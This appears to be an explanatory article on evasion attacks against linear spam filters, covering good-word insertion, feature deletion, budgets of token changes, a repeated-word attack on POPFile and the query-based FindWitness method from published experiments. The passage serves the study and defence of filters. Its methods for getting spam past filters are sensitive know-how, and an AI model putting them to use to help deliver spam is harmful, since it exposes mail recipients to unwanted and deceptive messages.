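# Good-word and feature-deletion attacks on linear spam filters, and the attacker's budget of token changes

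## What is a linear spam filter, and what counts as evading it?

A spam filter is a program that decides which incoming emails to deliver and which to block. Many filters learn from a large set of messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, using an algorithm that works out which words go with which label. A linear spam filter stores the result as one number per word. It adds up the numbers for the words in a new message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold.

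A spammer can lower a message's total score by adding words that usually appear in legitimate mail or by misspelling the words that mark it as spam. With enough of these changes, the total drops below the threshold and the message reaches the inbox. The number of changes needed depends on the filter, the message and what the spammer knows.

Researchers have mostly asked this question about linear filters, partly because they were so widely used. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) built an early one with a method known as naive Bayes. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* later described that method as very popular in commercial and open-source filters. Another reason is that a linear filter's score is a sum, so changing one word changes the score by exactly the number attached to that word, and one can calculate how many words an attacker must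 change.

### From a message to a score

The filter first splits the message into tokens. A token is usually a word, but Cormack's review *Email Spam Filtering* (2008) also lists pairs of adjacent words, overlapping runs of three or four characters, and synthetic tokens such as "subject:money", which records that "money" appeared in the subject line. The training messages supply a vocabulary of n tokens, each with a numerical feature. In the simplest scheme, the feature is 1 if the token is present in the message and 0 if it is absent. The message thus becomes a vector x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) whose entries are almost all zero.

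This step discards word order and repetition, so writing "meeting" ten times has the same effect as writing it once. Some filters store counts instead, but *Relaxed Online SVMs for Spam Filtering* (Sculley and Wachman, 2007) uses 0 and 1 because earlier work had found that this gave the best results for spam. A string outside the vocabulary has no feature, so the filter ignores "m0ney" if the training messages never contained it.

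Each feature has a weight wᵢ, positive for tokens typical of spam and negative for tokens typical of legitimate mail. The score of a message is the sum of the weights of the tokens present, plus a constant b called the bias:

score(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The filter blocks the message if the score is above zero. (One can equally leave out part of the constant and compare the sum with some other threshold; moving the threshold up by 1 is the same as moving the bias down by 1.)

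Suppose a filter has a bias of −2.0 and a message contains "money" (+3.1), "pills" (+2.4) and "hello" (−0.3). The message scores 3.2, so the filter blocks it. This score is the message's margin, the distance above zero that a spammer has to remove. Adding "meeting" (−1.5), "attached" (−1.2) and "Thursday" (−0.8) lowers the score to −0.3, and the message gets through. If the spammer instead disguises "money" so that the filter no longer recognises it, the score is 0.1, still slightly too high. Disguising "pills" as well lowers it to −2.3.

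### Where the weights come from

Naive Bayes starts from a probability question: given the tokens in this message, what are the odds that it is spam? Bayes' theorem expresses the answer through quantities one can count in the training messages, provided one assumes that tokens occur independently of each other within spam and within legitimate mail. That assumption is the "naive" part. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, call it usually oversimplistic, while noting that the classifier works surprisingly well anyway. Under it the odds are a product:

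P(spam | x) / P(legit | x) = [P(spam) / P(legit)] × ∏ᵢ [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds = log[P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σᵢ log[P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

Now write pᵢ for the share of training spam that contains token i, and qᵢ for the share of legitimate training mail that contains it. If the token is present, its term in the sum is log(pᵢ/qᵢ). If it is absent, its term is log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)). One can move all the "absent" terms into the constant and let each present token contribute the difference:

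wᵢ = log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ))

b = log[P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)) − log λ

Here λ is the odds above which the filter blocks a message. This is the linear score again, with each weight computed from the counts for a single token.

In an example from Cormack, "money" occurs in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and in 5 of 1,000 legitimate ones. The present term is log 20, about 3.0, and the absent term is log(0.900/0.995), about −0.1, so the weight is about 3.1. Cormack notes that spam filters often ignore missing words because they carry so little information, in which case the weight is about 3.0. A word with the opposite counts would have a weight of about −3.1, so a spammer who inserted it would cancel "money" exactly. Filters add a small constant to each count first, because words that never occur in one of the two classes would otherwise get infinite weights.

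Logistic regression produces a score of the same form. The spam literature often calls it a maximum entropy, or maxent, filter. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), which studies how many added words get blocked spam delivered, uses that name. Naive Bayes models how spam and legitimate messages are generated and sets each weight separately, while logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to maximize the probability the filter assigns to the correct labels of the training messages. If two words nearly always appear together, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, whereas logistic regression can divide it between them.

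The linear support vector machine, or SVM, also computes a weighted sum plus a bias and looks at the sign. Its training minimises the hinge loss, which is zero for a message whose score lies on the correct side of zero by at least 1 and otherwise equals the shortfall. With labels y = +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, the loss for one message is max(0, 1 − y · score). Training also involves regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages the algorithm from relying heavily on a few tokens. The full objective is

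½(w₁² + … + wₙ²) + C × (sum of the hinge losses)

and the constant C sets how much a training error costs relative to large weights. (SVM papers use "margin" for the gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples. This is related to a blocked message's margin in the sense above, but it is a property of the trained filter and not of one message.)

Sculley and Wachman tried values of C from 0.0001 to 10,000 on 6,034 messages and settled on 100. Accuracy was high and flat for every C of 10 or more and fell sharply below 1. The most accurate filters in their test were therefore lightly regularised. This is a slight concern for evasion because weak regularisation permits large weights, and a spammer most wants to find a large negative weight. Their filter also rescaled every message vector to the same length, so inserting a token slightly shrinks the contribution of all the others,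 and the simple sum of token weights needs a correction for such filters.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks. A false negative is a spam message that it delivers. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail blocked, and the false negative rate is the share of spam delivered.

False positives are usually the worse error, because the recipient may never look in the folder where the message went. Cormack's example is a message from one's spouse to "come home right away". Androutsopoulos and colleagues represent the difference with a number, λ. If blocking a legitimate message is as bad as delivering λ spam messages, the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed λ. They considered three values: 999 if the system deletes blocked mail, 9 if it asks the sender to resend it to another address, and 1 if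 nobody minds the sender's extra work. At λ = 999, blocking a single legitimate message was enough to make the filter worse than no filter on their test collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages.

Raising λ from 1 to 999 subtracts log 999, about 6.9, from every message's score, which is more than two words like "money" add together. Protecting legitimate mail this way makes the filter easier to evade, because the spammer has to lower each spam message's score by 6.9 less to get it through.

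A detection rate means little by itself, because any filter catches all spam if it blocks everything. Moving the threshold to let less spam through also tends to block more legitimate mail. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the whole trade-off, but the curves of two filters may cross, so that each is better at some settings. Researchers therefore often set the thresholds so that all the filters block the same share of legitimate mail, and then compare how much spam gets through.

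Lowd and Meek fixed the false positive rate at 10%. No email provider would tolerate losing a tenth of its users' real mail, but some of the apparent errors were errors in the labels, which came from Hotmail users who sometimes mislabelled messages or disagreed about what spam is. Cormack cites a study in which Hotmail users mislabelled about 3% of their own messages, so label noise plausibly explains part of the 10% but probably not all of it. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable to added words, as one would expect from the smaller margins. Any claim that a filter withstands some number of changes should therefore include the filter's false positive rate.

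### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means changing a message so that an already trained filter passes it. The attacker changes x but not the weights or the bias. Poisoning means corrupting the training data so that training produces different weights. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) call evasion an exploratory attack and poisoning a causative one. Their own attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time, was causative.

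The dictionary attack on SpamBayes depends on an organisation periodically retraining its filter on the mail its users receive. The attacker can get messages into the training set, but only with the label "spam". Each attack message contains an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words, so the retrained filter associates ordinary words with spam and starts to withhold legitimate mail. With 101 attack messages, 1% of a training set of 10,000, accuracy fell so far that most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack because the messages are so long. At 2%, they contained about seven times as many tokens as all the original training mail. SpamBayes combines its token scores using a statistical test rather than simple addition, but the distinction between the two attacks is the same for a linear filter.

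An evading spammer adds ordinary words to a message because the filter associates them with legitimate mail, and adding them doesn't change that association. A poisoning attacker uses the same words but wants to destroy the association, which would harm legitimate messages that arrive later.

The literature uses the same terms for different attacks. Nelson and colleagues call their method a dictionary attack, but Lowd and Meek use that name for adding random dictionary words to spam to evade a filter. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) uses "poisoning" both for attacks that try to get spam delivered (type I) and for attacks that try to make the filter block good mail (type II). Most of its type I attacks are evasion in the sense used here.

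### Insertions, deletions and the budget

A spammer trying to evade the filter has two basic moves. An insertion adds a token, changing its feature from 0 to 1. This lowers the spam score if the token is a good word, meaning one with a negative weight, and an attack made up of such insertions is called a good-word attack. A deletion changes a feature from 1 to 0, which lowers the score if the token is a bad word, meaning one with a positive weight. The spammer can delete a feature but keep the word readable by writing "vi@gra" or putting spaces between the letters.

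A substitution may count as two changes. Replacing "money" with "funds" deletes one feature and inserts another, and "funds" has its own weight. A disguised spelling also has its own weight if it has appeared in the training data. Legitimate senders hardly ever write "vi@gra", so the filter learns to treat it as a sign of spam. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, thought that most simple tricks fail because they leave traces found only in spam.

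The attacker's budget is the largest number of feature changes allowed in one message. In papers on deletion-only attacks, K usually denotes this budget, while n_max denotes a budget that covers both additions and deletions. The budget can also be a limit on a weighted total, in which changes that are harder to make count more.

### How much the attacker knows

By 2004, spammers were using both kinds of attack. They split words, swapped letters and added random words or passages of text, but Wittel and Wu wrote that year that there was relatively little research on such attacks. People still held firm opinions on whether the added text worked, and Graham-Cumming noticed that these opinions tended to follow commercial interest. Two companies selling other kinds of filter said it worked, while a company selling a Bayesian filter said it did not.

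The best sceptical argument came from Paul Graham, a programmer whose essays had popularised Bayesian filtering. He wrote in 2002 that spammers would need words especially common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names and terms from work, and that they had no way of finding them out. This is quite persuasive for a filter trained on one person's mail, but weaker for one shared across a whole organisation or a large provider, because a word list that gets spam through to one account will work for all the others.

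The 2004 and 2005 studies of this question differ mainly in how much the attacker knows. The weakest attacker knows nothing about the particular filter and has to guess good words, for example from lists of common English words. This is called a passive attack. In an active attack, the attacker can also send test messages, called queries, and learn whether each one gets through, which takes only an ordinary account behind the filter. Graham-Cumming instead used a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when the message is opened. Wittel and Wu point out that this signal shows only that something opened the message, not necessarily a person reading an inbox.

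In the strongest case, the attacker knows every weight and the bias. Dalvi and colleagues assumed complete knowledge in a 2004 paper on defending filters. Lowd and Meek objected that this was unrealistic, and for actual spammers it surely was. It is still the natural starting point for a calculation, because an attacker who knows the weights can find the smallest set of changes that gets a message through. An attacker who knows less can't succeed with fewer changes, and could match that minimum only by luck.

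## How many token changes does it take to cross the decision boundary?

Suppose an attacker knows every weight and the bias of a filter with 0-or-1 features, and the filter has blocked a message for scoring above the decision boundary of zero. The minimum number of changes is the fewest insertions and deletions that bring the message's score to zero or below.

The number of token changes is a rough measure of how much a spammer gives up to evade the filter. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) gives the usual reason for using it, the assumption that a heavily modified message conveys the spammer's meaning less well. The count treats all changes alike, whether the spammer disguises the product's name or adds "regards" at the end. That is clearly not quite right, but it makes the problem easy to solve exactly, and one can weight the changes differently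 afterwards.

### The gain from each change

Each token in the vocabulary offers the attacker one possible change, which is deletion if the message contains the token and insertion if it does not. The gain of a change is the amount by which it lowers the score. Deleting a bad word gains its weight, and inserting a good word gains the size of its weight. One formula covers both:

gᵢ = wᵢ(2xᵢ − 1)

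Deleting a token that is present (xᵢ = 1) gives a gain of wᵢ, and inserting one that is absent (xᵢ = 0) gives a gain of −wᵢ, which is positive for a good word. Deleting a good word or inserting a bad one has a negative gain, so the attacker never does either. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) uses the same gain with the opposite sign.

Take a message with five tokens, "free" (1.6), "pills" (0.9), "offer" (0.7), "click" (0.5) and "now" (0.3), and a filter with a bias of −1.4. The weights add up to 4.0, so the message scores 2.6, and this is its margin. The filter's vocabulary also contains four good words that are missing from the message: "thanks" (−1.1), "report" (−0.8), "Tuesday" (−0.6) and "regards" (−0.5). The attacker therefore has nine useful changes:

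| Change | Gain | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| delete "free" | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| insert "thanks" | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| delete "pills" | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| insert "report" | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| delete "offer" | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| insert "Tuesday" | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| delete "click" | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| insert "regards" | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| delete "now" | 0.3 | 7.0 |

An attacker who can only delete tokens starts with "free" and "pills". This lowers the score by 2.5, which is 0.1 too little, so the attacker must also delete "offer", making three changes. An attacker who can only insert tokens lowers the score by the same 2.5 with "thanks", "report" and "Tuesday", and must add "regards", making four. An attacker who can do both needs two changes. Deleting "free" and inserting "thanks" lowers the score by 2.7 to −0.1, and the message gets through.

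### Why the largest gains come first

Each of these attacks used the fewest changes possible, because the attacker made the available changes in order of gain, largest first, and stopped once their total gain reached the margin.

To prove this, let m be the margin, and number the useful changes so that g₁ ≥ g₂ ≥ g₃ ≥ …. Let Gₖ = g₁ + … + gₖ be the total gain of the first k. Because the score is a sum, each change's gain is independent of the other changes, so any set of changes lowers the score by the sum of its gains. No set of k changes can gain more than Gₖ, because replacing a change from outside the first k with a missing one from the first k never reduces the total, and repeating this turns the set into the first k changes. An attack with k changes can therefore succeed only if Gₖ ≥ m, and in that case making the first k changes is enough. The minimum number of changes is the smallest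 k for which Gₖ ≥ m.

The proof also holds if the attacker can only delete tokens or only insert them, with the list restricted to those changes. If all the gains sum to less than m, evasion is impossible.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, instead fix the budget n_max and find the lowest score the attacker can reach, so that they can measure how detection falls as the budget grows. Their solution goes through the features in decreasing order of absolute weight, inserting absent good words and deleting present bad words until the budget runs out. This is the same order as before, and the only difference is that an attacker with a fixed budget keeps making changes after the score reaches zero. With a budget of three, the attacker in the example would also delete "pills", lowering the score to −1.0.

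The calculation takes very little work because an attacker can sort the good words once and reuse the list for every message, skipping words the message already contains. Only the bad words need sorting for each message. Lowd and Meek used this method to compute the true minimum for each message as a benchmark for what an attacker could achieve without knowing the weights.

The deletion-only version also appears in research on explaining classifiers. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, wanted to tell advertisers why a classifier had labelled a web page as objectionable. Their explanation is a set of words whose removal would change the label. For a linear model, they take the page's highest-weighted words in order until the label changes, and *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) credits them with a formal proof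 that no smaller set would change it. The explanations often contained about a dozen words, which gives some idea of how many deletions a real document needs, although a web page is not an email and nobody had written those pages to evade the classifier.

Martens and Provost require only that an explanation contain no superfluous words, which is a weaker condition than being the smallest possible set. The four insertions in the example meet the weaker condition, because leaving out any one of them would put the score back above zero, but the attacker needs only two changes. An attacker who only undoes unnecessary changes may therefore end up with many more than the minimum.

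### A lower bound from the largest weight

One can get a quick estimate from the margin and a single weight. Let w_max be the largest absolute weight in the filter. No change gains more than w_max, so k changes gain at most k × w_max. A successful attack therefore has

k ≥ m / w_max

and since k is a whole number, one can round the right-hand side up. In the example, 2.6 / 1.6 is about 1.6, so the attacker needs at least two changes, and two turn out to be enough.

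The bound is often too low because it assumes that every change gains as much as the best one, while gains usually shrink as the attacker moves down the list. For deletions alone, it still gives two, but the true minimum is three. The largest weight may also belong to a bad word that the attacker cannot delete because the message does not contain it. If the same filter had a weight of 3.0 for "casino", the bound for this message would drop to one, although the message would be no easier to disguise. Replacing w_max with the largest gain available for the message avoids this second problem.

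The number of changes needed depends only on the ratio of the margin to the gains. Doubling every weight and the bias doubles both, so the attacker needs as many changes as before. To make evasion harder, a designer has to increase the margins of spam messages relative to the largest weights. Consistent with this, Lowd and Meek found that evading their maxent filter took fewer changes than evading their naive Bayes filter, and they attributed the difference to the maxent filter having more weights of large magnitude.

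The margin also depends on λ, which is how many times worse it is to block a legitimate message than to let spam through. Tripling λ would lower the example's margin by log 3, about 1.1, to 1.5, so deleting "free" alone would be enough to get the message past the filter.

### Deletion can run out

Deleting every bad word from a message leaves a score equal to the bias plus the weights of any good words present. If that score is still above zero, deletion alone cannot get the message past the filter. This can happen only if the bias is positive, which means the filter would block an empty message. A naive Bayes filter might have a positive bias if most of its training mail was spam, or if it treats the absence of common legitimate words as strong evidence of spam.

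If the bias in the example were +0.3, the message would score 4.3. Deleting all five words would lower the score only to 0.3, and making all four insertions would lower it only to 1.3, so neither method would cross the boundary alone. Combining deletions and insertions would still work, because the running total in the table reaches 4.4 after four changes.

In practice, a spammer is probably more likely to fail because some words have to stay. If the message must keep "free" because the offer depends on it, the other four deletions total 2.4, just short of the 2.6 required. An attacker who can also insert words can keep "free" and still cross the boundary in three changes, by inserting "thanks" and "report" and deleting "pills".

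An attacker can insert any good word in the vocabulary that the message does not already contain. Lowd and Meek's filters had almost 290,000 features, and about 23,000 remained even when the attacker was limited to ordinary words from a spelling dictionary. Very few emails contain more than a few hundred different words, so far fewer deletions are possible. With a vocabulary this large, the total gain from insertions will normally far exceed any message's margin, and an insertion attack fails only if something limits how much text the spammer can add.

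*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports similar results for attacks on a naive Bayes filter, using the same 481 spam messages as Androutsopoulos and colleagues. At the mildest of the three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 of the unaltered messages. It missed all 481 when the attacker could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the attacker could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms. A shortage of useful synonyms is a likely reason why the filter still blocked the other 73. The comparison is not exact, because the synonym experiment used a version of naive Bayes that counts repeated words.

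### When some changes cost more than others

Lowd and Meek point out that removing a product's name from an advertisement probably hurts the spammer more than removing most other words. They represent this with a separate cost for each feature. Writing cᵢ for the cost of change i, the attacker now wants to

minimise the sum of cᵢ over the chosen changes, subject to the sum of their gains being at least m.

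This is a form of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items of different sizes that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Dalvi and colleagues showed that finding the evasion that uses the least of the attacker's budget is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to find it in polynomial time.

Simple rules for choosing changes can use more of the budget than necessary, even in a small case. Suppose that in the example each insertion takes 1 unit of the attacker's budget and each deletion takes 3. An attacker who picks the changes with the highest gain per unit starts by inserting "thanks", "report" and "Tuesday", for a total gain of 2.5. The next choice is deleting "free", because its ratio of 1.6 / 3 is slightly better than the 0.5 for inserting "regards". The attack then takes 6 units, but inserting "regards" instead would have crossed the boundary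 with a total of 4. Picking the largest gains first does reach the minimum of 4 with these values. But if deleting "free" takes 6 units, that rule leads to an attack that takes 7, while four insertions would still take 4.

If every insertion uses one fixed amount of the budget and every deletion uses another, the exact answer is still easy to find. For each possible number of deletions, the attacker takes the deletions with the largest gains, then adds the insertions with the largest gains until the total reaches the margin. The combination that uses the least budget is optimal, because changes of the same type use equal amounts and should therefore be taken in order of gain.

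For arbitrary costs, Dalvi and colleagues used dynamic programming, a technique that builds up the solution from the solutions to smaller problems. It requires rounding the gains and the margin to multiples of some small unit. Let F(i, r) be the lowest cost of gaining at least r using only the first i changes on the list. The attacker either leaves out change i or makes it, so

F(i, r) = min{ F(i − 1, r), cᵢ + F(i − 1, r − gᵢ) }

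where F(i, r) is zero if r ≤ 0, and F(0, r) is infinite if r > 0. The cheapest evasion costs F(n, m), with n now standing for the number of changes on the list. In the example, working in units of 0.1, the calculation involves nine changes and 26 possible values of r, or at most 234 entries. The work grows in proportion to both numbers, so it becomes slow only if the margin is very large or the rounding very fine.

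A spammer therefore gets little trouble from the problem being NP-hard. In one of Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, the cost of adding a word was proportional to its length, and the attacker could add up to 200 characters to each message. Finding the best attack took around 500 milliseconds per message, compared with less than 5 when every added word cost the same. The filter missed 477 of the 481 messages. (Lowd and Meek prove a hardness result of their own, but it concerns an attacker who has to discover the signs of the weights by sending queries. It does not apply to one who already knows them.)

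A similar lower bound holds when changes have unequal costs. The total cost is at least m divided by the best available ratio of gain to cost, because no attack can exceed that ratio. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that a spammer would give up on a message if disguising it cost more than its delivery was worth, and they used the bound to identify some of these messages without a full search. In the example, with insertions costing 1 and deletions 3, the best ratio is 1.1, for "thanks". This gives a bound of about 2.4, while the true minimum cost is 4.

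### When one edit changes several features

A spammer who edits one word can affect more than one feature. For example, disguising "free" in a subject line might remove the word itself, a word pair that includes it, and the synthetic token that marks its appearance in the subject.

This causes a problem because edits can overlap, so the attacker can't simply add up the weights that each one removes. Suppose the filter in the example also has a weight of 0.5 for the pair "free pills", which appears in the message. This raises the margin to 3.1. Disguising "free" alone lowers the score by 2.1, and disguising "pills" alone lowers it by 1.4. These add up to 3.5, but both include the pair's 0.5, which can be removed only once. Together, the two edits lower the score by 3.0, which is less than the margin, so the filter still blocks the message.

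The proof that the largest gains should come first no longer applies to edits, because the gain from one edit depends on the others. It would still apply to features if an attacker could change each one separately. Biggio and colleagues' general framework allows for constraints such as features that an attacker cannot change independently, but their spam attack omits these constraints and changes the feature vectors directly. For a filter that uses word pairs, their method may therefore produce a combination of feature values that no actual message could have.

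A substitution counts as two feature changes, though the spammer may regard it as one. If the spammer replaces "free" with "complimentary", and the filter gives "complimentary" a weight of −1.0, the spam score falls by 2.6 and the message gets through. The substitution uses two feature changes, the same as the minimum found above.

Since a replacement affects at most two single-word features, a filter that withstands any K feature changes is guaranteed to withstand only K/2 replacements, rounded down. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, criticise the standard cost measures because they add up individual feature changes, which assigns a high cost to swapping a word for its synonym even though the swap may hardly affect the message. They propose a cost function that treats some features as equivalent.

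In Dalvi and colleagues' synonym experiment, each replacement counted as one change, and the attacker could choose only from the synonyms listed in WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. The gain from a replacement is the weight of the old word minus the weight of the new one, and the attacker can choose the best synonym for each word separately. Taking the largest gains first is still optimal because the filter counts repeated words, so the gains add up. With 0-or-1 features they might not, because two different words could have the same best synonym, and the second copy of it would not change the score.

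### When the filter adjusts for length

Some filters, including Sculley and Wachman's, rescale each message's vector to the same length before computing the score. With 0-or-1 features, a message containing t different tokens has a vector of length √t, so the score becomes

b + (sum of the weights of the tokens present) / √t

Every insertion or deletion now changes the contribution of all the other tokens. In the example, the weights add up to 4.0 and t is 5, so the score is 4.0/√5 − 1.4, or about 0.39. Deleting "now", a bad word with a weight of 0.3, raises the score to 3.7/√4 − 1.4 = 0.45, because the four remaining words contribute more.

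Words with a weight of zero can also help. Adding four of them leaves the sum at 4.0 but raises t to 9, which lowers the score to about −0.07. This works because the bias is negative and is not rescaled. With a bias of zero, neutral words could never change the verdict, because a positive sum stays positive when divided by a larger number.

An attacker can still find the exact minimum quite easily. Fixing the numbers of insertions and deletions also fixes t, and the best attack then inserts the words with the lowest weights and deletes those with the highest. The attacker tries every combination of these numbers that adds up to one change, then two, and so on, until an attack succeeds. In the example, one change is enough, either deleting "free" or inserting "thanks".

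### When one repeated word is enough

Filters that count occurrences have a more serious weakness. If each occurrence adds the token's weight again, the attacker can repeat one good word instead of finding different ones. In the original example, without rescaling, three copies of "thanks" would gain 3.3 and six copies of "regards" would gain 3.0, and either attack would change only one feature. The lower bound derived earlier is now a minimum for the number of occurrences added or removed, and is no longer useful for bounding the number of different tokens.

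Lowd and Meek show that if features can take any numerical value, an attacker never needs to change more than one feature, the one with the largest weight relative to its cost. Word counts nearly meet this condition for insertions, since a count can rise to any whole number. Deletions are limited because a count cannot fall below zero. Removing every copy of a bad word lowers the spam score by the word's weight times its count, and *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes Martens and Provost's method as ranking words by this product. But if the word appears four times, the spammer has to disguise all four copies.

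In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) showed that repeating a single word can defeat POPFile, a Bayesian filter that counts every occurrence of a word. They took a short pharmacy advertisement that POPFile had correctly rated as spam, with a probability of 0.9998, and added the word "one" 1,000 times. POPFile then rated it as legitimate with near certainty, even though "one" was only weakly associated with legitimate mail. POPFile's probabilities for the word were 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam.

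The published figures imply that 61 copies, far fewer than 1,000, would have been enough for POPFile to rate the message as more likely legitimate than spam. The original message had log odds of spam of about 8.67, and each copy lowers them by log(0.536/0.464), or about 0.143. Dividing 8.67 by 0.143 gives just under 61. With spaces, 61 copies take up less than 250 characters. The same arithmetic predicts log odds of about −134 after 1,000 copies, which agrees with the spam probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵⁹ that POPFile displayed.

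This attack needs hardly any knowledge of the filter. Guillion and Graham-Cumming looked at the word statistics of several long-time POPFile users and found that 50% to 80% of the most common English words, excluding those POPFile ignores, were good words for each user. They concluded that repeating one common word often enough would get spam through 50% to 80% of the time. Users normally reported that POPFile missed less than 1% of their spam. The 50% to 80% estimate is based on word lists, not on spam sent to the users, but the arithmetic above suggests that it is reasonable if the spammer adds enough copies of the word.

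They proposed ignoring more of the common words, ignoring words whose probabilities are close to 0.5, or limiting how many times one word can count in a message. With a limit of ten, "one" could lower the log odds by at most 1.43, and the attacker would need seven different words of the same strength to disguise the pharmacy advertisement. The attacker would still add 61 words in total, so the limit mainly forces the attacker to know more good words. SpamBayes and DSPAM, another Bayesian filter, already ignored repetition within a message, so 1,000 copies of "one" would have affected their scores no more than a single copy.

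## How many good words did attackers need in experiments?

A spammer who doesn't know a filter's weights has to guess which words are good or find out by sending test messages. In 2005, Lowd and Meek tested both approaches on the same two filters. To get half of the blocked spam delivered, the attacker had to add between 9 and about 2,000 words, depending on the filter and how the attacker chose them.

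### The two Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maxent filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had received before May 2004. Volunteers labelled the messages. According to Apache's wiki notes on a 2004 conference, they classified random samples of their own mail. Each volunteer labelled too few messages to train a personal filter, so both filters were global, trained on all the volunteers' mail. The test set was 10,000 messages from the first eight days of May, all sent to users whose mail was not in the training set.

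The filters used about 290,000 features, made up of every token from subject lines and message bodies, and many header features, that occurred at least ten times in the training data. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maxent filter let through 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

The raw weights of two filters are not comparable, so Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter's weights to give the median blocked spam message a margin of 1. A good word with a weight of −0.01 then removes 1% of that margin. Any set of good words whose weights add up to −1 is enough to get half of all blocked spam through, because it works on the median message and on every blocked message with a smaller margin.

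After rescaling, the most negative weight was −0.133 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.635 in the maxent filter. Dividing the margin of 1 by the size of these weights gives a lower bound of eight good words for naive Bayes and two for maxent. The true minimums are probably higher, and the strongest feature may not be a word a spammer can type into a message.

### Guessing without feedback

Lowd and Meek tested three kinds of passive attack, which differ in how the attacker chooses the words.

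In a dictionary attack, the attacker adds random words from an English dictionary. The filters' features included 23,000 dictionary words, and their average weight was positive, so adding them made spam look more like spam. The published figures imply an average weight of about +0.008 in the naive Bayes filter, so 132 random words would have doubled the median message's margin. In the maxent filter, the same effect would have taken 555 words.

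Adding random dictionary words backfired because, by 2004, most email was spam and many spam messages already contained random words. The filters had therefore seen a typical dictionary word more often in spam than in legitimate mail. Guillion and Graham-Cumming add that legitimate messages use a more restricted vocabulary, whereas words drawn at random from a dictionary are mostly uncommon. The attack might have done the spammer less harm, or even some good, against a filter trained on mail from before spammers commonly added random words.

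A frequent-word attack uses the most common words in ordinary English. Lowd and Meek assumed that the attacker could not easily get other people's legitimate email, so they took words from four public sources: Reuters news articles from 1987, written British English, spoken British English, and messages posted in 1992 on USENET, a network of discussion groups. They used the 1,000 most common words from each source except USENET, whose available list had only 865 after they merged duplicates.

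Common words did better than random ones, but most common words are also common in spam, so a filter gives a word like "about" a weight close to zero.

A frequency-ratio attack addresses this by also using spam, which is easy to collect. Lowd and Meek counted words in a public archive of spam from April 2004 and ranked English words by their frequency in ordinary text relative to their frequency in spam. They kept the top 1,000 words from each source, or the top 250 for USENET. This ranking method is very close to how naive Bayes computes its weights, except that the attacker uses news articles or conversation in place of legitimate email.

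The table gives the estimated number of words needed to get the median blocked message through.

| Source of words | Frequent words, naive Bayes | Frequent words, maxent | Frequency ratio, naive Bayes | Frequency ratio, maxent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| USENET | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

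Lowd and Meek extrapolated the frequent-word figures from the typical weight of a word on each list, and in seven of the eight cases the figure is larger than the number of words on the list. If these estimates are right, an attacker who added the entire list in those cases would still have had too few words. The exception is the USENET list against the maxent filter, where the attacker needed an estimated 845 words and the list had 865.

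Choosing words by frequency ratio reduced the number needed to 112 for naive Bayes and 149 for maxent. Lowd and Meek use these figures to summarise the passive attacks, but they somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because each comes from the best of the four word sources for that filter. The best source for naive Bayes was the worst for maxent, and vice versa, so an attacker with no feedback wouldn't know which to pick. Spoken English would have been the safest choice, requiring 159 words for one filter and 256 for the other.

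Lowd and Meek don't explain the reversal. One possible reason is that naive Bayes gives a large weight to any word that appears a few times in legitimate mail and never in spam. The Reuters list could include many such words. In maxent training, giving a rare word a large weight does little to improve the fit to the training data, and the USENET list contained only very common words.

Later researchers often gave the attacker better information. According to *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), some studies used the most frequent words in the legitimate messages of their own datasets as good words. Those words come from the same kind of mail that the filter learned from, so the results are not directly comparable with the passive attacks here.

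### Finding good words with test messages

An active attacker usually learns nothing from adding one word to a blocked spam message and checking whether it now gets through. Most spam messages score so far above the filter's threshold that no single word can bring them below it, so the message stays blocked whether the word was good or bad.

Lowd and Meek solve this by starting from a message that the filter only just blocks. They find one with a procedure called FindWitness, which needs a legitimate message that the filter delivers and a spam message that it blocks. Changing one word at a time, the attacker removes from the legitimate message the words that the spam message lacks, then adds the words that only the spam message contains. The attacker sends each new version to the filter and stops when one is blocked. That version differs by a single word from the one before it, which the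 filter delivered.

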